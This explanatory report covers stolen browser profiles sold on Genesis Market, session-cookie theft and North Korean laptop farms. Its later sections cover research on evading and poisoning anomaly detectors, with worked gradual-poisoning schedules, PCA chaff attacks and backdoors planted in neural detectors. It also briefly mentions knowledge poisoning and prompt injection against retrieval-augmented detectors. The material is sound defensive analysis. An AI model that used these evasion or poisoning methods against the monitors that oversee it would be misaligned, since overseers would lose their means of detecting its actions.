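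By March 2020, they had recorded about 262,000 profiles from 213 countries and territories. None came from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan, a common pattern in Russian criminal markets. About 12% contained no browser data and were useless for this kind of impersonation. Only 4.3% included a fingerprint taken directly from the victim's device. For the others, the market offered to generate one from the rest of the stolen data.

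Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96, and the most expensive 5% of profiles cost more than $20. To find out what raised the price, the researchers collected details of the stolen accounts for a random sample of 13,512 profiles and fitted a linear regression to those on sale at full price. The table shows the main effects from the model that includes all the properties.

| Property of the profile | Change in asking price |
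|---|---|
| Data for a cryptocurrency service | +$10.12 |
| Data for a bank or payment service | +$6.20 |
| Data for an online shop | +$3.22 |
| Data for services such as email or streaming | +$2.31 |
| Data for social media | +$1.68 |
| Each fingerprint taken directly from the device | +$1.11 |
| Ten times the national income per person | +$0.97 |
| Each website with stolen data | +$0.10 |

Take a victim in a country with an income of $40,000 per person, whose profile has data for 30 websites, including email and social media but no bank. The model's base value is −$3.70, so the predicted price is:

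−3.70 + 0.42 × ln(40,000) + 2.31 + 1.68 + 30 × 0.10 ≈ $7.74

The price rises to $13.94 if one of the 30 websites is a bank, but only to $8.85 with a fingerprint taken directly from the device.

### What the prices reveal

The model explained 79% of the variation in price, nearly all of it through the accounts a buyer could access. The number of cookies had no significant effect. Buyers therefore paid mainly for access to money, and little for a closer imitation of the victim. But every buyer got the impersonation software, so price differences between profiles don't measure how much buyers valued being able to impersonate victims at all.

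A service gains little from recognising a device that criminals have already copied, as the prices show. If a thief can buy the password, cookies and fingerprint together for $8, checking the last two adds less than $8 to the cost of the attack. That might discourage someone who wants to hijack a streaming account, but not someone who expects to empty a bank account.

Asking prices may also not reflect what buyers want. Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, studied purchases over 161 days in 2021. They sampled each day's new profiles and recorded which ones disappeared for good, because the market removed a profile from its listings after a sale. They conservatively estimate that buyers bought about 20,000 of nearly 98,000 profiles, at an average of $27 each. More than half of the sales they observed over six days came on the first day.

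North America accounted for 12% of the profiles but 35% of the sales, while Europe accounted for 62% of the profiles and 44% of the sales. Relative to supply, North American profiles sold about four times as often as European ones. The kinds of stolen account in a profile largely determined its asking price but did little to predict whether it sold. The victim's browser and its cookies mattered much more. Campobasso and Allodi suggest that buyers cared more about whether an attack would work than about how many accounts it could reach. Buyers may have favoured Chrome profiles simply because the market's own extension ran in Chrome. The model explained only 28% of the variation in purchases, so much of what buyers wanted remains unknown.

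### Testing copied fingerprints at real sites

For ethical reasons, Campobasso and Allodi did not buy any profiles, so they could not check whether the disguise worked. The best evidence on that comes from *Phish in Sheep’s Clothing* (2022), in which Lin, Ilia and colleagues used their own accounts to test 300 popular websites that offered a second factor and appeared to use fingerprinting.

On each site, they first logged in from a Mac with Chrome until the site recognised it. They then entered the correct password on a Windows laptop with Edge, which they had not used there before, to confirm that this triggered a challenge. If the site seemed to rely on fingerprints, they tried again from the Windows laptop using the Mac's fingerprint. The attack succeeded if the site no longer asked for a second factor.

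Only 16 of the 300 sites used fingerprints to recognise a device, and the rest used cookies. The copied fingerprint deceived 10 of the 16, including a bank, a credit card company and a cryptocurrency trading service. At one of the ten, it suppressed an email warning about a new device instead of a challenge. The outcome depended on how the site treated the IP address:

| Treatment of the IP address | Sites | Deceived |
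|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 | 5 |
| Any address in the victim's city accepted | 2 | 2 |
| Stricter check, but the site trusted an address that the visitor could falsify | 3 | 3 |
| Address the victim had used before required | 6 | 0 |

Ten of 300 sites is a small share, but fingerprints were more common on sites with valuable accounts. Two of the four banks tested and four of the eight tax-preparation services used them. The researchers chose the sites partly by hand, so these shares do not represent the web as a whole. Sites also changed their checks during the study. One trading service began to require a second factor by default for new accounts but did not change existing accounts.

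Criminals were already collecting some of the necessary data. Of 330 fake login pages, 74 recorded every characteristic needed to pass the check at the bank the researchers had deceived. All 330 pages imitated that bank and were collected between May 2020 and April 2021.

The 284 sites that relied on cookies were safe from this particular attack because a fake login page cannot read another site's cookies. Malware on the victim's computer can read them, so a Genesis profile could also work on those sites, although Lin and colleagues did not test any profiles from the market.

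The same checks penalise users who protect their privacy, making them look less familiar than a thief with a good copy of someone's profile. When Lin and colleagues used Brave, a browser that randomises part of its fingerprint to prevent tracking, the sites that checked that part asked for a second factor at every login. Sites that recognise devices by cookie also fail to recognise users who regularly clear their cookies.

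### The police action of April 2023

On 4 April 2023, police in 17 countries, led by the FBI and the Dutch police, acted against the market and its users. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) reports 119 arrests, 208 property searches and 97 home visits to warn or question suspects. The market then had over 1.5 million listings, each for an infected device or hijacked account, covering more than 2 million identities. Prices ranged from $0.70 to several hundred dollars, and profiles that gave access to online banking cost the most.

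Europol's figure of 1.5 million is hard to compare with the researchers' 262,000. At the 2021 rate of about 600 new profiles a day, the market would have reached only about 940,000 by April 2023, even if none had been sold. Either the market grew much faster in other years, or Europol counted differently, for example by including sold profiles.

Europol says the market's browser let criminals into accounts without triggering checks for a new location, browser fingerprint or operating system, but it does not give a success rate. According to an official statement quoted by TechTarget, Genesis sold the type of access that ransomware groups look for, so a copied profile could also give attackers their first access to a company's network.

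*Law enforcement just arrested 120 people in an international malware crackdown* (Tucker and Bajak, 2023) reports that the people arrested were users of the market and that officials seized 11 domain names. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions, it said the market was based in Russia, according to The Star's *Operation Cookie Monster* (2023). Two months later, someone bought Genesis, including its infrastructure and impersonation software, according to Campobasso and Allodi's slides. Europol had announced that police seized the infrastructure, but they probably did not get all of it.

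### Stolen sessions skip the login

The buyer of a copied profile usually still has to log in. The service compares the fingerprint, cookies and location with its records, and can challenge the buyer if something doesn't match. A thief who has a valid session cookie doesn't need to log in, because the service treats requests with that cookie as part of the session the victim already started. If the victim completed a second factor for that session, the thief doesn't need the code.

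| | Copied fingerprint or device cookie | Stolen session cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thief need the password? | Yes | No |
| What happens to the login check? | The thief satisfies it | The thief skips it |
| Does a second factor at every login help? | Yes | Not while the session lasts |
| What stops the thief? | A new password, or a check that the copy fails | The end of the session |

A service can check the user again after login, but this seems to be rare. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier large study of stolen cookies that found only one site where such checks kept the researchers out. They tested a web infrastructure service that at first compared each session's browser and IP address with the user's earlier ones, so stolen cookies worked only from an address the victim had used. The service later removed both checks, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and the cookies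 then worked from any device and address.

Checking a session only against the fingerprint would not have stopped a Genesis buyer, whose profile could supply both. Checking the IP address as well would probably have stopped a buyer with a nearby proxy, but it would interrupt a genuine user whose phone switches from home Wi-Fi to the mobile network.

### The trade in 2025 and 2026

Infostealers still supply the trade. Criminals sell the stolen data as "logs", each taken from one infected computer. *Tracking What Works* (2026) analysed 53,896 logs that the monitoring company Flare observed between June and August 2025. They included the browser history, a list of files and details of the machine, from which a buyer can learn much about a victim's habits.

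Infostealers took 1.7 billion credentials in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security company Flashpoint cited in Muncaster (2026), *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*. The number of victims is much smaller, because one computer can hold dozens of passwords. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that three programs, Lumma, RedLine and Vidar, accounted for 85.7% of the incidents in one dataset, and that criminals can rent such tools for as little as a few hundred dollars a month.

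One current market has adopted the search function that made Genesis convenient and added AI-written descriptions. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) reports that buyers can type a request, such as access to a healthcare provider, and filter the results by city, internet provider or IP address. Prices start at $0.25. A log from a Canadian eye clinic's computer, probably at the front desk, cost $10 and held 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies.

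Hudson Rock, the security company that found the market, matched several logs to its own records. Some of these logs came from computers infected within the previous 24 hours. The company did not verify the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of logs, or confirm that anyone had completed a purchase. Its technology chief, Alon Gal, said that many services fail to monitor infections, reset exposed passwords promptly or end the stolen sessions. If so, a fresh log can remain useful to attackers even after a security company has noticed it.

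Thieves use stolen sessions for more than bank fraud. Anthropic has warned that infostealers take session cookies for its AI model Claude, and that thieves then use the model at the account holder's expense, according to *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026). The thieves don't need the password, as *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) points out. The malware JSCeal can also reuse Google sessions from stolen cookies, according to *JSCeal Malware Can Bypass Google Authentication Using Stolen Session Cookies* (The Hacker News, 2026).

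Campobasso and Allodi suggested that companies watch such markets for their own login pages, which Genesis named in its listings. A company that finds one could temporarily require a second factor from all its staff. It would have to act within about a day because profiles sold quickly. It would also have to end existing sessions to stop a thief who has a session cookie.

### When more features help

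A service that responds to copied fingerprints by checking more characteristics can stop a thief who has to guess or imitate each separately, but not one who obtains them all from the same infected computer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service requires an exact match on every characteristic. One thief has a 50% chance of guessing each characteristic correctly. Another has bought a profile that reproduces all of them 90% of the time. For the genuine user, there is a 2% chance that any given characteristic has changed since the last login, independently of the others.

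| Characteristics checked | Guessing thief passes | Profile buyer passes | Genuine user fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 90% | 33% |

Checking 20 characteristics instead of five makes almost no practical difference to the profile buyer, but it more than triples the number of genuine users who fail. Real services usually tolerate a few changes, which lets many of those users through but also allows a thief's copy to be slightly wrong.

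An additional check helps if the thief needs a different method to get past it. The IP address was such a check in Lin and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers could copy the victim's browser but could not connect from the victim's home. A rented IP address in the same city was enough for two sites but not for the six that required a previously used one. Even this stricter check would fail if the malware could also relay the thief's traffic through the infected computer, since one infection would then supply both the profile and the address.

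The strict address check also rejects genuine users whose address has changed. A secret key that never leaves the device avoids that problem, and malware that copies the browser's files does not get the key. However, a user who loses the device also loses the key.

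## North Korean IT workers and laptops hosted in the United States

A secret key stored on a laptop shows that the laptop is taking part in a login, but not who is operating it. North Korea has exploited this gap to place its programmers in remote jobs at American companies. They apply under stolen or borrowed American identities, and each company sends a work laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A paid host there keeps the laptop running, and the programmer controls it from abroad. Officials call such a home a laptop farm. The employer sees its own device on an American home connection, in use during American working hours.

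### How a hosted laptop works

Matthew Knoot ran a laptop farm from his homes in Nashville between July 2022 and August 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, employers addressed the laptops to "Andrew M.", an American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. Knoot logged in and installed remote desktop software, which let a North Korean control the laptops from China while appearing to work in Nashville.

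In a Massachusetts case, the Justice Department alleged that the hosts used login details supplied by the workers, so they did not have to steal any passwords. Some of those hosts attached a keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) switch, a device that lets someone operate a laptop over the internet as if sitting in front of it. An employer who searches such a laptop for remote desktop software may find none.

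A hosted laptop connects to the employer's server itself, so the gap between TCP and TLS reply times, which can expose a residential proxy, does not reveal the remote worker. If a round trip between the server and the house in Nashville takes 20 ms, the laptop's TCP and TLS replies both take about 20 ms, wherever the worker is. The delay to China affects only the separate connection between the worker and the laptop. An impossible-travel check also misses the worker, because the laptop stays in the house.

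### The Chapman case

Christina Chapman ran a far larger laptop farm from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. Her scheme involved 309 American companies, two foreign ones and 68 stolen identities, and generated more than $17 million in revenue, according to Justice Department figures in the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Investigators seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023. Chapman had labelled each one with a note of the company and identity it was used for.

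She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. A laptop in China no longer connects from Arizona, so its user would need another way to hide their location, such as a VPN or a proxy.

The scheme ran for three years, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. The workers often got their jobs through temporary staffing companies, so a company that issued a laptop may have relied on the staffing company's identity check. Chapman and the workers gave false information to the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. They also created false tax liabilities for over 70 Americans, because employers reported the wages under the stolen names.

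Chapman received some of the wages in her own bank accounts and passed money on to people overseas. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. Fortune (2025) reported that she had charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help. That is about 1% of the scheme's revenue, or roughly $570 for each company deceived. Requiring an American home address therefore added little to the cost of the fraud.

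### What the employer's checks established

| Check | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Company laptop | The login came from the device the employer had issued | Who was operating it |
| US home address | The laptop had reached an American home and connected from there | Whether the employee lived or worked there |
| Valid account | The person logging in had the new employee's login details | Whether the new employee was the person named on the application |
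| Regular hours | Someone was working during the American day | Where that person was |
| Identity details | They belonged to a real American | Whether the applicant was that American |

All of these findings could be accurate, but the employer wrongly assumed that the employee was where the laptop was and that the applicant was the person named on the documents.

A host can supply a US address, but someone still has to work during US business hours. In winter, nine to five in New York is 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in China. NBC News' *'We've got a live one.'* describes a suspected North Korean worker, known as Jo, who usually started by 5 a.m. Eastern time and worked late into the night, often six days a week. Earnings targets may explain such hours. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the leader of one group in Russia was responsible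 for making sure its workers met their targets.

A rule that flags logins outside the working day might catch Jo's early starts, but it would allow most of Jo's other hours. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, tells online work platforms to look for unnaturally long working hours. That check would also flag a genuine freelancer working long hours for several clients to meet a deadline.

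### A baseline with no genuine user in it

Someone who steals an account has to resemble its owner, which is why buyers on Genesis Market paid for copied profiles. A new employee has no earlier record to match, so if an impostor is hired, the detector builds its baseline entirely from the impostor's logins.

Microsoft's detector, for example, would record the host's address, the company laptop and the worker's hours as normal during its seven-day learning period. Later logins would match that baseline, and the worker would never have to change one based on another person's activity.

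The LinkedIn score can rate the real person as far more suspicious than the impostor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the host's broadband provider carries 10% of the company's logins and 98% of this employee's. Ignoring reputation and the user term, the impostor scores 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.1. If the real Andrew M. then obtained the password and logged in from home, the provider might also carry 10% of the company's logins but have a smoothed probability of only 1% for this account. That login would score 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, about 100 times as high as the impostor's. A longer login history makes the difference larger.

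According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), North Koreans increasingly get a job and then pay a fraction of the salary to a freelancer, usually in or near Pakistan, India or Nigeria, to do it. The laptop and its address stay the same, so a detector that compared devices and locations would not flag the change of worker, though one that compared typing or writing style might.

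Comparing accounts with each other is more promising, since 90 employees in one house would stand out. But Chapman's laptops came from many companies, and a company with only one laptop there had nothing to compare it with. A staffing agency or a security company that monitors many employers has a better chance of seeing the pattern. The pattern is harder to see in newer farms because, according to the FBI, the workers now use more homes with fewer laptops in each.

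### Later prosecutions and official estimates

Besides hosts, the business included identity sellers such as Oleksandr Didenko, in Kyiv, who sold and rented stolen identities through a website. He managed up to 871 of them and helped run at least three American laptop farms, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. Prosecutors alleged in the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024) that one of his customers asked him to send a laptop from one of his farms to Chapman's. To the employer, the transfer would have looked like an employee moving house.

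Kejia Wang supervised at least five American hosts, including Zhenxing Wang. Together, the hosts kept hundreds of company computers. A worker in this group spent more than two months accessing a California defence contractor's files, some of them under export controls, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Erick Prince used his own company to supply employers with "certified" IT workers he knew were abroad.

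| Defendant | Prison sentence | Companies affected | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 102 months (July 2025) | 311 | Over $17 million |
| Didenko | 60 months (February 2026) | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Kejia Wang | 108 months (April 2026) | Over 100, with Zhenxing Wang | Over $5 million, with Zhenxing Wang |
| Zhenxing Wang | 92 months (April 2026) | See Kejia Wang | See Kejia Wang |
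| Knoot | 18 months (May 2026) | At least 4 | Over $250,000 |
| Prince | 18 months (May 2026) | Over 64, with others | Over $943,000, with others |

Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that the FBI targeted more than 40 Texas homes in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five devices per home, which fits the FBI's account of smaller farms. The Justice Department also charged two Americans and several Chinese and North Korean nationals over a scheme that earned about $3 million from some 70 companies, but did not say whether that case was connected to the Texas searches.

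The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026) estimates that North Korea made nearly $800 million from such schemes in 2024. The cases in the table total about $24 million over several years, or 3% of the estimate for 2024 alone. Either prosecutors have reached only a small part of the trade or the estimate is too high. The Treasury does not explain how it made the estimate.

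An earlier estimate, quoted by SecurityWeek, was $250 million to $600 million a year from roughly 4,000 workers. With that many workers, $800 million would average $200,000 each. That is high for an average but possible, since American officials say some individuals earn up to $300,000 a year. The number of workers is also uncertain. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the 11-government Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, found them in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 in China.

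### What exposed the workers

The clearest account of an employer catching an impostor is that of John Kurrle, a 62-year-old defence contractor with a top secret clearance who let others apply for jobs in his name. They sent at least 88 applications and received nine offers, according to Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*. A California company hired "Kurrle" for a military AI project and sent a laptop to Kurrle's house in Virginia. On a video call to verify his right to work, the company noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It ended the job after 32 hours of onboarding, before the impostor had done any of the military work.

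The name, clearance and address all belonged to Kurrle, who lived at that address, so checking them against each other would have revealed nothing. Only the face on the call didn't match, and the company might not have noticed anything if Kurrle had joined the call himself. The FBI reports that North Koreans now pay Americans to join such calls, attend interviews, give fingerprints and take urine tests.

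Outside researchers can also find hosts, though not always with certainty. Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX told Kapko that researchers had already identified Kurrle as a host, but that Barnhart had not known until recently whether Kurrle was a victim of impersonation. *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2026) describes cooperation with private companies as central to the Texas operation. One of those companies, CrowdStrike, looks for North Korean IT workers on its customers' networks.

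The published accounts of these cases do not report that a check on login location or working hours exposed anyone. They describe the search of Chapman's house but not what led investigators there, so such a check may have played a part that officials have not disclosed.

### What officials recommend and whom it may exclude

In its October 2026 notice, the FBI advises employers to check identity throughout a person's employment and to look for several warning signs together, since no single one is reliable. The signs include remote desktop software, KVM switches, downloads unrelated to the job, and frequent changes of bank account or address. For hiring, the FBI suggests E-Verify (a government service that compares a new employee's details with official records), a US passport, several forms of identification or a live check. The joint alert adds in-person interviews. These checks require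 more effort from an impostor, but both documents warn that paid stand-ins may appear in person.

Suppose a company has 10,000 remote employees, five of them impostors, and each of three signs appears in 80% of impostors and 5% of genuine employees. Any one sign flags four impostors and about 500 genuine employees. Investigating only people who show all three signs would flag two or three impostors and about one genuine employee if the signs were independent, but they are unlikely to be. A genuine systems administrator, for example, may use remote desktop software, a KVM switch and unusual programs for the same job.

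The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives that harm legitimate employees and exclude qualified applicants. The warning suggests that officials take the problem seriously, but the FBI gives no figures for how many people it affects.

The recommended signs suggest which honest applicants are most at risk of being wrongly rejected. The FBI (2025) tells employers that the workers often claim to have studied outside the United States, as many genuine immigrants did. The joint alert lists awkward phrasing in a profile as suspicious, but acknowledges that North Koreans can use AI to write convincingly. An honest applicant who writes imperfect English may therefore attract more suspicion than an impostor who uses AI. Meeting in person is also harder for someone who lives far from the office or works remotely because of a disability.

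The FBI also advises against relying on lists of names that North Koreans have used. Many of those names belong to people whose identities were stolen, so an employer who blocks a listed name may reject the real person's job application.

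## Experiments that shifted a detector's idea of normal

When someone breaks into an existing account or network, the detector compares their activity with a baseline of other people's behaviour, unlike when an impostor is hired under a false name. The intruder can try to evade detection in two ways. In mimicry, they make the attack resemble the baseline, as thieves do when they rent an internet connection near the victim. In poisoning, they feed the detector misleading activity until the baseline has shifted enough to include the attack.

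Defenders can make mimicry harder by recording more detail. Poisoning is more difficult to prevent because it exploits baseline updates, which detectors need. People change jobs and networks grow, so a detector that never updated its baseline would flag more and more genuine activity.

### Mimicry on a file server

Wagner and Soto (2002) developed the idea of mimicry in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* and tried it on a detector called pH. It monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. During training, pH records every run of six consecutive calls. Afterwards, it treats any unrecorded run as a sign of attack.

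The researchers trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server. They then wrote software to search for a version of the attack made up entirely of recorded runs. The software could not disguise the original attack, because that attack needed three calls that the server never made in normal use, but it could disguise a variant that did similar damage without those calls. The disguised variant had about 135 calls, eight that did the harm and the rest padding, and contained no run that pH would have flagged as unusual.

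Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the recorded baseline but did not run it as a real attack on a protected computer. They tested only one attack, one server program and one detector, because they could not obtain the source code of any other detector. They concluded that they had shown the risk existed, but not how large it was. In the same year, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion used different methods to hide attacks from a detector of this kind (*Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, 2002). Wagner and Soto thought the two sets of results agreed.

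The detector was easy to evade partly because it recorded which calls a program made but not their details, such as which file the program opened. A login check has a similar gap if it records the city and hour of a login but not what the user does afterward. Wagner and Soto advised designers to record such details and to keep the baseline as small and precise as possible. A smaller baseline leaves attackers less to imitate, but it also excludes more of the unusual things genuine users do.

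### Ten weeks of gradual poisoning

Suppose a detector monitors an office that sends 100 units of traffic a week. It raises an alert if traffic exceeds 1.5 times the mean, and at the end of each week it updates the mean:

new mean = 0.7 × old mean + 0.3 × observed traffic

An intruder wants to copy a large set of files, which would bring the week's traffic to 400 units. The detector would flag this at once because its alert level is 150. The intruder instead adds enough meaningless traffic each week to bring the total to 1.4 times the current mean, just low enough to avoid an alert. Each update then raises the mean by 12%, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 1.12.

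| Week | Traffic that week | Intruder's share of it | Mean after the update | Alert level after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0% | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 140 | 29% | 112 | 168 |
| 5 | 220 | 55% | 176 | 264 |
| 10 | 388 | 74% | 311 | 466 |

After ten weeks the mean is 3.1 times the original, and the intruder can copy the files without an alert. Discarding flagged activity before updating, as many detectors do, would not have helped here, because the detector never flagged anything.

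The third column shows the attack's weakness. If the office's own traffic stays at 100 units, the intruder has to supply nearly three quarters of the total by the tenth week. An intruder who could add at most 40 units a week would push the mean towards 140 and the alert level towards 210, but no further.

### Poisoning the detector of a backbone network

The best-known experiment on poisoning an anomaly detector is in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). *ANTIDOTE* used six months of traffic from 2004 on Abilene, an American research network, recorded in five-minute intervals. The network had 12 sites and therefore 144 possible routes, counting those that entered and left at the same site.

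The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in a large set of measurements. On Abilene, four patterns captured most of the variation across all the network's links. The detector removed these patterns from new traffic and raised an alert if what remained was too large. The patterns capture the daily rise and fall of traffic across the network, but normally not a sudden flood along one route.

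The simulated attacker planned such a flood to overwhelm a victim's computers. Beforehand, the attacker added junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The chaff made traffic on that route vary more, so large swings there looked normal to the detector after its next round of training.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge:

- The uninformed attacker added chaff at random times.
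- The locally informed attacker knew the current traffic on the link where the chaff entered, and added most when that link was already busy.
- The globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The researchers called this unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method.

In the one-off version, the attacker poisoned a single week of training data and launched the flood the following week. Without poisoning, 3.67% of floods evaded the detector. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the locally informed attacker evaded the detector 28% of the time and the globally informed attacker 38%. With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector did little better than random guessing. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had reported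 a similar rise, from 4% to 24%, for 10% extra traffic.

At a 28% evasion rate, the detector still catches most floods. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the attacker could try again, although each failure would raise an alert. The test weeks were the ones in which the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest attacks.

The gradual version, called "Boiling Frog", spread the poisoning over several weeks. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it had flagged. When the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, half of the floods evaded detection after three weeks. At 15% a week, more than 70% did. To get half of the floods past the detector after a single week of poisoning, the attacker had to add about 18%. Three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the gradual attack needed almost as much added traffic by the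 end, but it avoided a large jump in any one week. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff when traffic grew by 5% a week or less.

The results for gradual attacks come from simulated traffic that stayed steady from week to week. The real traffic changed so much over the six months that the PCA detector worked inconsistently even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic is the easiest case for a detector, so a failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. Their argument is reasonable, but the exact percentages may not apply to a real network, where ordinary changes could hide the chaff or cancel its effect.

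### Training that resists extreme values

The same researchers built a detector, also called ANTIDOTE, that is harder to poison. Ordinary PCA looks for patterns with the largest variance, and a few extreme measurements can dominate that variance. The detector replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the measurements from their median.

Suppose five measurements are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. Their standard deviation is about 8, and their median absolute deviation is 5. If an attacker raises the last measurement to 400, the standard deviation rises to about 135, but the median absolute deviation is still 5.

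ANTIDOTE also sets its alert level from medians and allows for more extreme values than a bell curve would predict. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on it and that it protected nearly all the routes. Without poisoning, its false positives and missed attacks on this network barely differed from those of ordinary PCA.

A median resists poisoning only while the attacker alters a minority of the measurements. In the ten-week example, the intruder raises every week's traffic, so the median would rise too. Robust training can also discount genuine activity because few people do it, which matters for small groups of users.

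### Limits on how far a baseline can move

Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how much misleading data an attacker needs to make a detector accept an attack as normal in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They studied a simple detector that represents each event as a point, takes the average of past points as its centre, and flags anything farther from the centre than a fixed radius. It updates the centre after each event it accepts. An attacker can shift the centre most effectively by placing each new point just inside the radius, in the direction of the planned attack.

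The result depends on whether the detector forgets. Let n be the number of training points at the start, i the number of points the attacker adds, and D the distance the centre moves, measured in radii. If the attacker controls all the new data, then:

unlimited memory: D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

fixed window of n points: D = i/n

With unlimited memory, each new point counts for less than the one before, so the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. It grows only in proportion to the distance with a fixed window, because each new point displaces older data. The table gives approximate numbers for n = 1,000.

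| Distance the centre moves | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

The formula for the fixed window holds if the detector blends each new point into its average or discards old points at random. Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that discards the old point most similar to the new one, a rule meant to preserve variety, but the attacker's progress was still linear.

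The outlook for defenders is much better if the attacker supplies only part of the data. If the attacker's share is ν and the detector accepts all genuine activity, the expected movement has a ceiling however long the attack lasts:

D ≤ ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by at most 0.05 radii, and one who supplies half can move it by a full radius. The 40-unit limit in the ten-week example is similar, because genuine traffic keeps pulling the mean back.

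Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 genuine web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of attack. When the attacker controlled all new data, they had to replace at most 35% of the training points before the detector accepted the attack. When genuine requests kept arriving, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. They then simulated one of the harder cases, for which they had calculated a minimum of 15.2%, and the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic but succeeded at 16%.

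Supplying 15% of a busy website's traffic would be expensive and conspicuous. A single user's baseline offers much less protection. The median Telenor customer logged in twice in a year, so a thief who used that customer's account once a month would produce 12 of the year's 14 logins, or 86%. The formula does not apply directly, because a login score is not a centre with a radius, but there is very little genuine activity to counteract the thief's logins.

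As a second safeguard, Kloft and Laskov propose restoring an earlier, safe version of the detector and temporarily switching off updates once the false positive rate passes a limit. As poisoning moves the centre, some genuine events fall outside the radius and become false alarms, and the detector no longer learns from them. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, so the centre moves faster.

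In the researchers' tests, the normal false positive rate was 0.1%. They considered 0.5% a reasonable limit, since a lower one might stop updates too often. With that limit, a service with a million genuine events could get up to 5,000 false alarms before learning stopped, compared with the normal 1,000. The service needs a reliable estimate of the rate, so the researchers suggest holding new data back, for 24 hours for example, before the detector learns from it.

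Kloft and Laskov derive these guarantees by assuming that genuine activity keeps the same average and spread throughout the attack. But if genuine activity never changed, the detector would have little reason to keep learning. A company reorganisation or a holiday can also raise false alarms, and a detector that paused its updates in response would stop learning just when its users' behaviour had changed.

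### Experiments on newer detectors

Recent research confirms that attackers can corrupt a detector through its training data, but much of it studies methods other than a gradual shift. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in detectors that use neural networks to judge summaries of network connections. A detector with a backdoor works almost normally except on traffic that contains a hidden trigger, which it misjudges. The researchers planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000.

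That is thousands of times less than the 5.5% in Kloft and Laskov's most vulnerable case, but the two figures measure different things. An attacker can only shift a single average, and shifting it far takes a lot of data. A neural network can learn a narrow exception from a few examples without changing how it judges everything else. A defender who watches for a rise in false alarms would therefore probably miss a backdoor. Spelter and colleagues instead look for the features of the traffic that set off the trigger, and compare the detector's behaviour with that of a simpler reference model.

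Some newer detectors keep learning after installation and retrain on a stored selection of old examples so that they do not forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that this store adds a risk, because the detector uses it at every later update. A poisoned example can keep influencing the detector from the store, whereas it would eventually drop out of a fixed window. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* covers the related danger of poisoned reference material that a detector looks up before judging an event.

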